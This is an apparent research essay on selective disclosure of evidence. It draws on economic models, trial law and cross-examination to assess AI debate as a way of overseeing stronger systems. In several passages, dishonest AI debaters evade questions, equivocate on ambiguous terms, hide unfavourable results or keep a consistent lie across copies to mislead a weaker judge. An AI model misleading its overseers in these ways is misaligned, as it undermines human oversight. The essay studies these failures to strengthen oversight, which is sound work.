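The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if an advocate might have no evidence to disclose. Suppose half of the sellers never had their product scored and cannot prove this. Sellers with a 5 or more still show their certificates, but those with 0 to 4 can now stay silent, and the buyer cannot tell them from the sellers who have no certificate. A buyer who works this out will estimate a silent seller's score at about 4.1. Her estimates are right on average, but she overrates the product that scored 0 and underrates many good products that nobody scored.

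The twelve-test example has the same structure. Suppose the fact-finder knows that a company ran either six or twelve tests, with equal probability. The advocate has room for six reports and shows six favourable ones whenever it has them. As before, each test has a 0.6 probability of favouring the claim if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Six favourable reports can reach the fact-finder in two ways:

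- The company ran six tests and all six were favourable. The probability of this is 0.6^6 = 0.047 if the claim is true and 0.4^6 = 0.004 if it is false.
- The company ran twelve tests and at least six were favourable. The probability of this is 0.842 if the claim is true and 0.335 if it is false.

The odds on the claim are therefore (0.047 + 0.842) to (0.004 + 0.335), or about 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. This is well below the 92% a naive fact-finder would reach, but well above the 50% that the full record supports when six of the twelve results are unfavourable.

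The limit on reports is a bigger problem than the uncertainty about the number of tests. A fact-finder who sees six favourable reports can already be 96% sure that there were twelve tests, because six favourable results out of six are rare even if the claim is true. But under the limit, an advocate with six favourable results and an advocate with ten would both show six. Without the limit, an advocate with ten would show all ten, and a fact-finder who saw only six would draw the right conclusion.

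| What the fact-finder believes about the number of tests | What the advocate shows | Probability of the claim after six favourable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Six | Every favourable result | 92% |
| Six or twelve, equally likely | At most six favourable results | 72% |
| Twelve | At most six favourable results | 72% |
| Six or twelve, equally likely | Every favourable result | 55% |
| Twelve | Every favourable result | 50% |

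Milgrom analysed a similar limit, in which the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that each unseen item is no better than the worst one reported. If every reported item is as favourable as possible, the unseen items could still be of any quality.

Honest advocates also lose from uncertainty about whether they ran other tests. If an advocate ran only six tests, all with favourable results, its claim deserves 92% confidence but gets 72%. The advocate would benefit from proving that it ran no others, but that is very hard to do.

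### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that it depends on the fact-finder and on what the parties want:

- Competition may be unnecessary if the fact-finder reasons strategically and is well informed about both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Unravelling then does the job.
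- Competition is not generally enough if the fact-finder is unsophisticated or poorly informed.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for a fact-finder's lack of sophistication and prior knowledge.
- In other settings, the fact-finder needs both competing parties and a sophisticated scepticism.

The case of opposed interests is the most useful one for debate, and the twelve tests show why it works. Suppose two advocates both hold all twelve results and want opposite verdicts. Either can show the fact-finder the whole record, so neither has to accept an outcome worse than the 50% that the record supports. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can expect to do better than that. If the advocate for the claim shows six favourable results, its opponent shows the other six. Because the opponent knows about all twelve tests, the fact-finder does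 not have to be suspicious or even know how many there were.

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary (*Competition in Persuasion*, 2011), parties are sufficiently opposed only if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. Two shops selling the same unreliable washing machine compete fiercely for a customer, but neither wants her to learn that the machine breaks down.

An opponent can also make silence more informative. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which two parties present their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. In his model, the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can allocate the burden of proof by deciding which side loses if neither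 produces evidence.

An example much simpler than Shin's model shows how this can work. A customer says that a parcel never arrived, and the courier says that it did. A delivery record would settle the dispute, and is equally likely to favour either side. The courier has a 90% chance of having a copy and the customer a 10% chance, and each produces it only if it helps their case. If both are silent, the arbitrator should find for the customer, because the courier would fail to produce a favourable record only 10% of the time, while the customer would fail to produce one 90% of the time. An arbitrator who follows this rule is wrong in 5% of cases. A neutral investigator who has a 50% chance of finding the record, and otherwise guesses, is wrong in 25%.

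In the 1996 working-paper version, Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, but this is not true of an arbitrator's own information. However, the comparison somewhat favors advocates because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the model, the two advocates have two independent pieces of information between them and the investigator has only one. The arbitrator also has to know which party probably holds the evidence, a question courts ask before giving a missing-witness instruction.

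### Juries that take the evidence at face value

In the models of opposed interests above, either advocate can show all the evidence. In practice, litigants often have to produce their own evidence, and many jurors show the selection neglect found in laboratory experiments. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, modelled a jury that neglects selection and is also biased before the trial. The jury still reaches the same decision as it would with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

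*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) explains its model using a coin. The coin's probability of landing heads represents the true strength of the plaintiff's case, which both litigants know but the jury does not. Each side pays for every flip. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads and the defendant only tails, but the jury treats everything it sees as a random sample.

A simplified calculation shows how the jury can still get the right answer. Let *p* be the probability of heads, *H* the number of heads the plaintiff shows and *T* the number of tails the defendant shows. A biased jury starts as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails, and estimates *p* as (*a* + *H*)/(*a* + *b* + *H* + *T*).

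The plaintiff needs 1/*p* flips on average to get one head, and the defendant needs 1/(1 − *p*) to get one tail, so evidence for the weaker side is more expensive. Each side stops when another useful result would cost more than it gains. One more head raises the jury's estimate in proportion to *b* + *T*, the weight on the other side, and one more tail lowers it in proportion to *a* + *H*. If flips cost both sides the same, setting each side's gain equal to its cost gives:

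(*a* + *H*)/(*b* + *T*) = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The jury's estimate is therefore exactly *p*, whatever its initial bias. Suppose *p* is 75% and the jury starts as if it had seen 5 heads and 15 tails. If a flip costs a little under 0.2% of the amount at stake, the plaintiff will show 70 heads and the defendant 10 tails. Added to the jury's starting counts, these make 75 heads and 25 tails, so the jury's estimate is 75%. If the jury had started with 15 heads and 5 tails, the plaintiff would have shown 60 heads and the defendant 20 tails, and the estimate would have been the same. The side the jury leans against gains more from each new item, so it works harder.

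This result is elegant but fragile. If flips cost the defendant half as much as the plaintiff, the ratio in the example falls from 3 to 1.5 and the jury settles on 60%. The result also depends on the form of the jury's bias. In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, the bias adds to the evidence. Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, challenged the finding with a jury whose bias multiplies its estimate. Botelho reports that competition does not remove this kind of bias and can make it worse. Farmer and Pecorino also found that strong jury bias tends to lower the quality of the cases people bring. An AI judge that discounted every argument from one side would have a bias closer to the multiplying kind, and more evidence might not correct it.

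*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) reached a more cautious conclusion than the pair's first paper four years earlier. In its model, an adversarial court bases its estimate on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court takes the average of a neutral sample. The parties know more than the inquisitor, but the inquisitor is neutral, and neither system is better in all circumstances. This is probably because the midpoint between the highest and lowest values is a very good estimate of the centre of a set of numbers when they are spread evenly between two limits, but a poor one when a few are extremely large or small.

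### When competition hides evidence, and when evidence misleads

Competition can even reduce what people learn. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies, each with a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half do so only if that drug has more than a 50% chance of working well for them. Each company decides whether to reveal how well its drug works for each consumer.

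If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious consumers now buy. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival sells to 40%, because the consumers who always buy something switch to the rival when they learn that the revealing company's drug works badly for them. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal everything.

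If each company can also reveal how well its rival's drug works, each gains by exposing the other. Full disclosure then becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither company would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that each party must be able to produce alone any more informative outcome that the parties could produce together. If this holds, competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. If it fails, competition leaves the audience with less information under some preferences. In one of their examples, there are two facts and each firm can reveal only one. Every firm would most like the public to know both facts, but would rather it knew neither than only one. Silence is then an equilibrium, because no firm can reveal both facts by itself.

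In their model, advocates choose which investigations to carry out. The results are public, so nobody can hide an unfavorable one. An advocate who can investigate first and then choose what to show has more opportunity to mislead.

Genuine evidence can also mislead a perfectly rational fact-finder. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) imagine a man accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. He has a video, time-stamped 9.20 p.m., of himself at a stadium 20 miles away. He could have driven fast enough to do both, but an innocent man is perhaps more likely to have such a video. Bull and Watson call this the face-value signal. The jury may also infer something from his decision to show the video, which is the litigant-type signal.

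The two can be far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that innocent defendants are twice as likely as guilty ones to have the video, and that the jury starts from even odds. At face value, the video makes it 67% likely that the defendant is innocent. Now suppose the jury believes that guilty defendants who have the video always show it, perhaps because they planned the alibi, while innocent ones show it only a quarter of the time. The odds on innocence become 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, and the probability falls to 33%. If the jury believes the reverse, the odds are 2 × 4, or 8 to 1, and the probability is 89%.

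No one can tell from the video which belief is right, and the defendant has to guess what the jury thinks. In the worst case, only guilty defendants show the video and the jury believes that only innocent ones do. Bull and Watson conclude that, to guard against this, a court should exclude evidence whose face value is weak compared with what the litigant privately knows. They see this as a justification for the American rule that lets judges exclude relevant evidence that could mislead a jury.

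Their main model has only one litigant, so it does not show how much of the problem an opponent would fix. Another solution in the model is to guarantee that the jury sees the video whenever one exists. The defendant's choice would then reveal nothing about him, and the video would count only for what it shows.

### Which assumptions hold in AI debate

AI debate meets the assumption of opposed rewards better than many trials do. Its designers can make one debater's gain equal the other's loss, which rules out the drug companies' problem, because that arises only when both companies can gain at once. But the rewards are opposed only between the two answers under debate. If both answers are wrong, neither debater gains by saying so. In the holiday example from "AI safety via debate", a traveller who ought to stay at home would hear good arguments for both Alaska and Bali. The debate is zero-sum,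 but it fails the condition that Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise as some party wanting the truth known, whatever it is.

Equal access to evidence is easy to arrange if the evidence is a fixed set of files that both debaters can read. It is harder if they run their own tests or searches. Froeb and Kobayashi's model suggests that this could still work, but only if both can gather evidence at the same cost. A debater with a bigger computing budget or better search tools would be like the defendant with half-price coin flips. For some questions, access cannot be equal. For example, an AI system defending its own earlier work may know which approaches it tried and abandoned, while its opponent may not. Shin's result suggests that the judge should at least be told who had access to what, so that it can count silence against the debater who probably had the evidence.

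The assumption that evidence is easy to verify is more doubtful. A judge may confirm that a test report is genuine and still not understand what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) separates this problem from withholding by modelling a case where everyone knows all the evidence and the two sides offer competing interpretations of it. If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both sides offer the best one, because any exaggeration loses. If the court makes mistakes, both sides exaggerate, and its decisions are biased towards the side whose interpretation is more extreme and less likely. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations or as the amount of evidence grows.

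The judge in an AI debate is less capable than the debaters by design, so some of this bias could remain even after the judge has seen all twelve results. More evidence might not reduce the bias as it does in the model, because a real judge has limited attention. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes that nobody can drown out another party's information with useless messages. A debater with no good answer to six unfavourable results could try to hide them among sixty irrelevant ones. A strict length limit would prevent this but bring back the problem in the table, where a judge cannot distinguish six favourable results from ten.

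The judge has less need to know the scope of the evidence if the other assumptions hold. With opposed rewards and equal access, the opponent can produce the missing tests even if the judge never suspected they existed. Consultancy has no opponent to do this, and in a debate with unequal access the opponent may not be able to. Suppose only the debater arguing for the claim could run the tests, and it shows six favourable results. Its opponent can warn that there may have been twelve tests. But if the debater can show only six reports, a judge who reasons perfectly about that possibility will still be 72% confident in the claim, and a judge who ignores the warning will be 92% confident.

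## What do opposing counsel and cross-examination add?

If one side presents six tests and its opponent suspects there were twelve, the opponent can ask how many there were, even without being able to produce the other six. In American and English trials, the side that calls a witness questions them first. The other side then cross-examines, and the first side may follow with a redirect examination to repair any damage. American law relies on cross-examination so heavily that a witness can mislead a court with a true answer without committing perjury, because the opposing lawyer is responsible for asking a follow-up question.

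### The duty to ask the next question

*Bronston v. United States* (1973) concerned Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company could not pay its creditors. At a hearing to trace the company's assets, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he himself had kept an account in Geneva for nearly five years. The lawyer did not follow up on the answer. A jury later convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction.

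Chief Justice Burger accepted that in casual conversation people might take the answer to mean that Bronston had never had a personal account. But the perjury statute covers a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston believed what he stated. Burger saw no reason to broaden the statute when the examining lawyer could have solved the problem with one more question. He also worried that honest witnesses, who often miss the point of a question under pressure, might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for what their answers implied.

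The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, a guide for federal prosecutors, therefore explains that the jury considers whether the witness believed the answer, not whether he meant to mislead. A legal article, *Perjury by Omission*, interprets the ruling as protecting even a witness who deliberately leaves out material information.

The protection has limits. The trial judge gave the example of someone who entered a shop fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times, said five. Burger doubted that the answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. By the same reasoning, "six" would be a false answer if a lawyer asked how many tests the company had run. But if the lawyer asked only whether any tests had supported the product, the witness could truthfully say that six had. Unlike Bronston's answer, which was visibly off the point, this one would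 give the lawyer no hint that anything was missing.

Burger also explained why fraud law is stricter than perjury law about creating a false impression with selected true statements. A fraudster usually chooses and arranges what he says, while in court the lawyers and the judge largely control what a witness discloses. On this reasoning, most AI debaters are closer to the fraudster than to the witness, since they write their own arguments and pick their own evidence. Designers who want to be as lenient as *Bronston* towards true but misleading statements would also need the kind of questioning that justifies that leniency in court.

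### What two partisans do to the evidence

Before lawyers question witnesses in court, they have to find evidence and decide what to present. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied both steps with 104 first-year law students, who acted as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The issue was whether Adams had acted in justified self-defence.

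The students bought facts from the experimenters in five rounds, at a rising price, and then chose which ones to present. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning, and half were neutrals, who were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student knew whether the other lawyer was a partisan or a neutral. The experimenters set the share of favourable facts among those a student bought at 25%, 50% or 75%.

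Partisans presented almost nothing that hurt their clients, while neutrals presented nearly the same mix of facts that they had found. Lind and colleagues then matched students into pairs to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers together:

| Pair of lawyers | Split of the facts they found | Split of the facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
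| Partisan (first number) and neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Partisan (first number) and neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| Partisan (first number) and neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |
| Two neutrals | 50–50 or 25–75 | about the same |

Two partisans therefore distorted the evidence only when it was uneven, and always in favour of the weaker side, because the partisan with the weaker case searched harder. Against another partisan, students with mostly unfavourable facts bought an average of 27.5 facts, and students with mostly favourable facts bought 17. If each side had presented only its favourable facts, the weaker side would have shown about 7 and the stronger side about 13, a split of 35–65.

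This gives only limited support to the traditional claim that partisans uncover more evidence. When the facts were balanced or favourable, partisans searched no harder than neutrals. Every type of pair also presented about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 20.

Lind and colleagues saw some value in the tilt towards the weaker side. The first evidence lawyers find may favour one side by chance, and two partisan lawyers would partly correct that imbalance, whereas two neutral ones would pass it on to the judge. But if the evidence as a whole really is split 25–75, the tilt will make the judge underestimate the stronger case.

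To see how much these distortions could matter, suppose a pair presents twenty facts, each of which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5, as in the twelve-test example, and the judge treats them as a fair sample. When two partisans turn a 25–75 split into 36–64, the judge's confidence in the stronger side falls from 98% to 91%, which would rarely change the verdict. When a partisan and a neutral turn an even split into 60–40, the judge becomes 84% confident in a claim that warrants only 50% confidence.

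The second result suggests a risk in using an AI critic to oversee a system that is rewarded for winning approval. If the system reports only the points on one side, a critic that fairly reports points on both sides may not offset it.

Partisans also presented slightly more unfavourable facts when they faced another partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that highly motivated students had misread some unfavourable facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed the research in 1977, suggested that these students expected their opponent to reveal the facts anyway and thought the facts would do less damage if they came out early. Defence lawyers often ask their own clients about past convictions for this reason. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, advocates can be led to disclose unfavourable evidence because they expect an opponent to find it.

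The critics also pointed out that each student had only one case, whereas a busy lawyer might neglect a weak case to work on a better one. This objection has less force for AI debaters, because designers can give them the same budget for every question. The critics mainly complained that the researchers had exaggerated the contrast between legal systems. In continental Europe, the judge asks most of the questions, but opposing lawyers still suggest evidence and can question witnesses afterwards.

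### Who knows what to ask about

Damaška's *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) makes a deeper criticism, mainly of an experiment that the same team published in 1972. Students acting as judges heard fifty prepared facts about a similar fight, either from one speaker or from two opposing speakers. Students primed to expect guilt resisted this bias better when there were two speakers.

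Damaška objected that the judges listened passively in both versions of the experiment, although the essence of the continental system is that the judge investigates. It also had no independent way to tell whether a verdict was correct, so the students who followed their bias could have been right. The 1973 experiment has a related gap, since it measured what evidence would reach a judge but had no judge decide a case. Damaška proposed filming a staged crime in front of witnesses and comparing each system's findings with the film.

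He also thought partisan questioning could distort or hide evidence. Lawyers prepare their witnesses, who may unconsciously fill gaps in their memories with what the lawyer seems to want. Narrow questions can keep out much of what a witness knows, and some facts may stay hidden because neither side wants them known.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues later ran an experiment comparing an adversarial procedure with an inquisitorial one, in which a referee investigated. Each dispute had a right answer, and the party who deserved to lose always knew a discrediting fact. When nobody else knew anything about that fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and produced more accurate decisions. When the party who deserved to win had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

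The opponent needed only some idea of what to look for, not the missing evidence itself. In the twelve-test example, the clue could be an invoice from the laboratory or a reference to "test 9" in one of the six reports. A debater without such a clue may do no better than a judge who asks the questions.

A follow-up, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), examined the cases in which the decisive facts never came out. In Shin's model, the arbitrator counts silence against the party who probably has the evidence, but the decision-makers in the experiment did not. They were also more inclined to divide the money equally in the adversarial version. An opponent whose questions fail to bring out the facts therefore cannot count on the judge to work out what the silence means.

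### Cross-examination as a test for missing evidence

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The legal historian John Langbein called this claim "nothing more than an article of faith". Wigmore himself warned that a lawyer could use cross-examination to make truth look like falsehood.

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model how it could do both. In their model, there are one or two pieces of evidence. The first is fairly reliable, and the second, if it exists, is conclusive. If the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, presents a favourable first piece and the defendant presents nothing, then either there is no second piece, or it favours the defendant and the plaintiff is hiding it.

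Cross-examination in the model gives the court only a fallible sign of whether the plaintiff is hiding something. It cannot produce the second piece. Suppose a lawyer asks a laboratory manager whether she ever discussed further tests with the company, and she says yes. That could be because the laboratory ran six more tests, or because the company considered more tests and decided against them. The cross-examiner stops there, since a full explanation might help the witness. On redirect, the company's lawyer asks what came of the discussion.

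The cross-examiner wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail his test, so he makes it as hard to pass as he can while ensuring that failure still persuades the court to rule against a plaintiff. At that point, a plaintiff who fails is as likely to deserve to win as to lose. Ruling against all who fail therefore corrects some wrong decisions and creates an equal number of new ones.

The table below applies one of Fluet and Lanzi's numerical examples to 1,000 cases in which the plaintiff has shown a favourable first piece of evidence and the defendant has shown nothing. The plaintiff is hiding a second piece in 150 of them. In the other 850, the first piece points to the wrong answer 30% of the time. The calculation holds each side's search effort fixed.

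| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Errors corrected | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | none | none | 0 | 0 | 405 |
| Cross-examination only | 35.9% | 81.5% | 214 | 214 | 405 |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 4.8% | 54.5% | 94 | 29 | 340 |

Redirect examination lets some plaintiffs who were hiding evidence win cases they would otherwise have lost, but it does the same for far more plaintiffs who were honest. The plaintiffs who still lose gave the most suspicious answers, so the court is more often right to rule against them.

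Questioning also changes how hard the parties look for evidence. A defendant who can cast doubt on the plaintiff's evidence has less need to find his own, and a plaintiff gains less from finding evidence that the defendant may discredit. In the same numerical example, allowing only cross-examination reduces the defendant's chance of finding the evidence from 50% to 31%, and the plaintiff's from 86% to 79%. The share of correct decisions falls from 76.8% to 73.7%. Allowing redirect as well raises it to 77.4%, slightly higher than with no questioning. If the court could see all the evidence directly, it would be right 85% of the time.

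The small gain is not guaranteed. In a second example, where the available questions more easily make an honest witness look dishonest, decisions are correct 76.0% of the time even with redirect, which is worse than with no questioning. Fluet and Lanzi therefore conclude that a tribunal should either disallow cross-examination or combine it with redirect or a substitute for redirect.

One substitute for opposing counsel is a neutral examiner who asks the questions. In the model, a judge who can ask the same questions as two opposing lawyers gets the same information they get together. Under a similar proposal for sexual-assault hearings at American colleges, the accused would submit questions and a neutral examiner would choose which to ask.

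These results depend on the court knowing how often honest and dishonest witnesses fail the test. A judge who thought only liars looked evasive would make more mistakes than the table shows. The main version of the model also assumes that a cross-examiner will try to raise suspicion even when he knows the plaintiff has hidden nothing. One of the paper's referees observed that this would be unethical and possibly illegal for a lawyer, but an AI debater rewarded only for winning has an incentive to do it.

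### Questioning a copy of the opponent

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how researchers at OpenAI added cross-examination to AI debate in 2019. People played the debaters and argued over tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one.

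In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater often escaped by evading questions. One honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of an iceberg varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Burger's remedy for evasion is to press the witness again, but these debaters had limited space, and the judge had trouble tracking which questions remained unanswered.

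The researchers then made the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, which exposed a problem with ambiguity. A dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". Displacement is the amount of water a floating object pushes aside. If "its" refers only to the ice, the displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it refers to the ice and the trapped air together, the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the honest debater attacked. The honest debater could not reliably explain the trick within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

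The solution was to let a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment when it wrote the disputed text. It works as follows:

1. The system makes a copy of the debater that has not seen anything that came later.
2. The opponent asks the copy what the text meant, for instance whether "the iceberg" includes the air.
3. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning.
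4. If they contradict each other, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

A saved copy of an AI system can be cross-examined without having seen the rest of the debate, whereas a human witness cannot forget the rest of the trial. In theory, cross-examining saved copies also lets debate settle harder problems. With optimal play, the class of problems it can settle grows from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

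The method could also help with selective evidence. Suppose a debater runs twelve tests and presents only the six favourable reports. Just afterwards, its opponent could ask a copy of the debater how many tests it ran. If the copy answers twelve, the judge learns that six results are missing. If it answers six, it has lied rather than just left results out, and checking a log of the tests could reveal the lie.

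Without a log, however, the lie could succeed. Questioning copies is good at catching a debater that changes its story, but if the debater decided to hide the tests before the system copied it, every copy can give the same answer, six. The theoretical result avoids this problem by assuming that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest one would already know about all twelve tests.

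### Whether the questioned debater can reply

Under the OpenAI rules, the questioner could ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This makes sense against a dishonest debater, since a single contradiction may expose it. But it also lets the questioner present selective evidence about an honest one. If an honest debater gives a clumsy or misleading answer 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one such answer.

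The consequences could be serious, because under the rules, judges were supposed to rule against a debater if there was compelling evidence that it had lied or misled. A commenter on the write-up raised a similar concern about a variant in which two human teammates had to give matching answers, saying that a questioner could ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably answer differently.

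The rules did let the questioned debater reply, because after each round of arguments both debaters could object to what the other had presented, including a quoted answer. If the questioner disputed the objection, it could become the subject of the next round. This partly serves the purpose of redirect, but the reply comes from the current debater, who has seen how the answer is hurting its case, so the judge has less reason to trust that explanation than one from the copy. A closer equivalent would let the questioned side ask the same copy a follow-up question and would show the judge both exchanges together. The copy would still know nothing about the later debate, so it could not tailor its explanation to that debate.

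Other debate formats rely on ordinary turn-taking. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) recommends free-text debates in which the judge considers the whole transcript. A debater can then answer an accusation in its next turn, though it can also avoid answering, as the dishonest debaters did at OpenAI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), both debaters write each round at the same time, after reading the earlier rounds, so neither can answer an accusation first made in the last round. A designer could fix this by barring new accusations from that round.

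The same experiment let the judge comment after each round, and in its consultancy condition the judge questioned the single AI system directly. This resembles the neutral examination that Fluet and Lanzi regard as a substitute for redirect. But the two are equivalent only if the judge can ask questions as good as the lawyers', and the judge in an AI debate usually knows less than the debaters. The judge also has to make good use of the answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) finds that human and model judges differ in this.

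In some formal protocols, "cross-examination" involves no questions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses one in which the first debater breaks a long computation into steps and states a probability for each. The second debater, called the cross-examiner, either accepts each number or stops the debate and says the number is wrong. If the cross-examiner never objects, the first debater wins. The first debater needs no redirect, because the dispute is over one number that the judge can check.

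## Does AI debate protect its judge from selective evidence?

AI debate often protects a judge who cannot see the source material, provided that both debaters can see it. In the two main experiments, people answered questions about a story they had not read. In one, they were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single advocate. In the other, the figures were 88% and 78%. Debate helps less reliably when the judge already has all the evidence and lacks only the skill to assess it. Several recent experiments put the judge in that position, so we can learn less from them about selective evidence.

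### Debaters who can select but cannot lie

The oldest debate experiment is also one of the cleanest tests of selective evidence. In the digit game that Irving and colleagues devised, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One program named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, and neither could misreport a pixel.

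The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from a few random pixels. From six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose three pixels each, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels in total, the judge was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest program won on 85.2% of the images when the programs chose them. The test was hard for the honest program because it won an image only if it beat all nine possible wrong digits.

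The dishonest program also had to name its digit before revealing anything. When it could instead win by leading the judge to any wrong digit, the honest program's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. An advocate who has not committed to a claim can wait to see what evidence is revealed and then choose the claim that fits it best.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke. The honest program could have ruled out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules did not allow it. A debate format would have a similar gap if it let advocates show what a search had found but not that a search had found nothing.

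The team also built a version for people, in which two debaters argued in words about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult. If one debater described a pixel falsely, the other could win by revealing it, so not revealing it amounted to conceding the point. Treating silence as a concession is sceptical inference, and it works here because the judge knows that both debaters can see the whole picture.

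The digit game had no condition with a single advocate, but *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) did, using text instead of images. Each program tried to win support for one answer to a question about a passage, and could only quote sentences from that passage. The passages came from English exams for Chinese students. People recruited online saw the question, its four possible answers and one quoted sentence, but not the passage.

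When people saw no sentence, they chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. A sentence that the most effective program selected to support that answer nearly doubled the figure, to 31.1%, though the sentence contained nothing false. When the same program supported the right answer, the share of people choosing it rose from 52.5% to 74.6%, a larger gain in percentage points.

When programs for all four answers each chose a sentence, people saw about a fifth of the passage. With the best programs, they answered 73.2% of the questions correctly, a large improvement on 52.5% but below the 82.3% for people who read the whole passage. But people did just as well (73.5%) with a similar amount of text that annotators had picked without trying to support any particular answer. This fits Kobayashi and Froeb's conclusion that neither partisans nor neutral investigators always produce the better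 evidence.

Perez and colleagues also used models as judges, including BERT, an early language model. In one dialogue about the next fifty years, programs arguing for three different answers each found a sentence that made BERT more than 99% confident in their own answer.

### Judges who have not read the story

Later researchers let debaters argue in their own words, which is closer to a trial but gives an advocate more ways to mislead. The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension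 Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy still did not improve.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests some reasons. The judges had 90 seconds to skim the text, so they may have trusted their own reading more than the debaters. The debates also ended after at most one rebuttal, so nobody had to keep defending a misleading claim.

The researchers on that later project changed both features. Their judges never saw the story, and could extend a debate as long as they liked for a small penalty to their score. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debating team. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. Debaters could therefore lie about the story in their own words, but could mislead with quotations only by choosing which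 ones to show.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. Consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. The researchers reviewed the wrong verdicts by hand to find the causes, and a verdict could have more than one. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had left out something important. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each condition, so the 52% and 46% figures are rough.

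The amount of evidence quoted did not indicate its quality. Consultants quoted an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for a pair of debaters, but judges still did worse with consultants.

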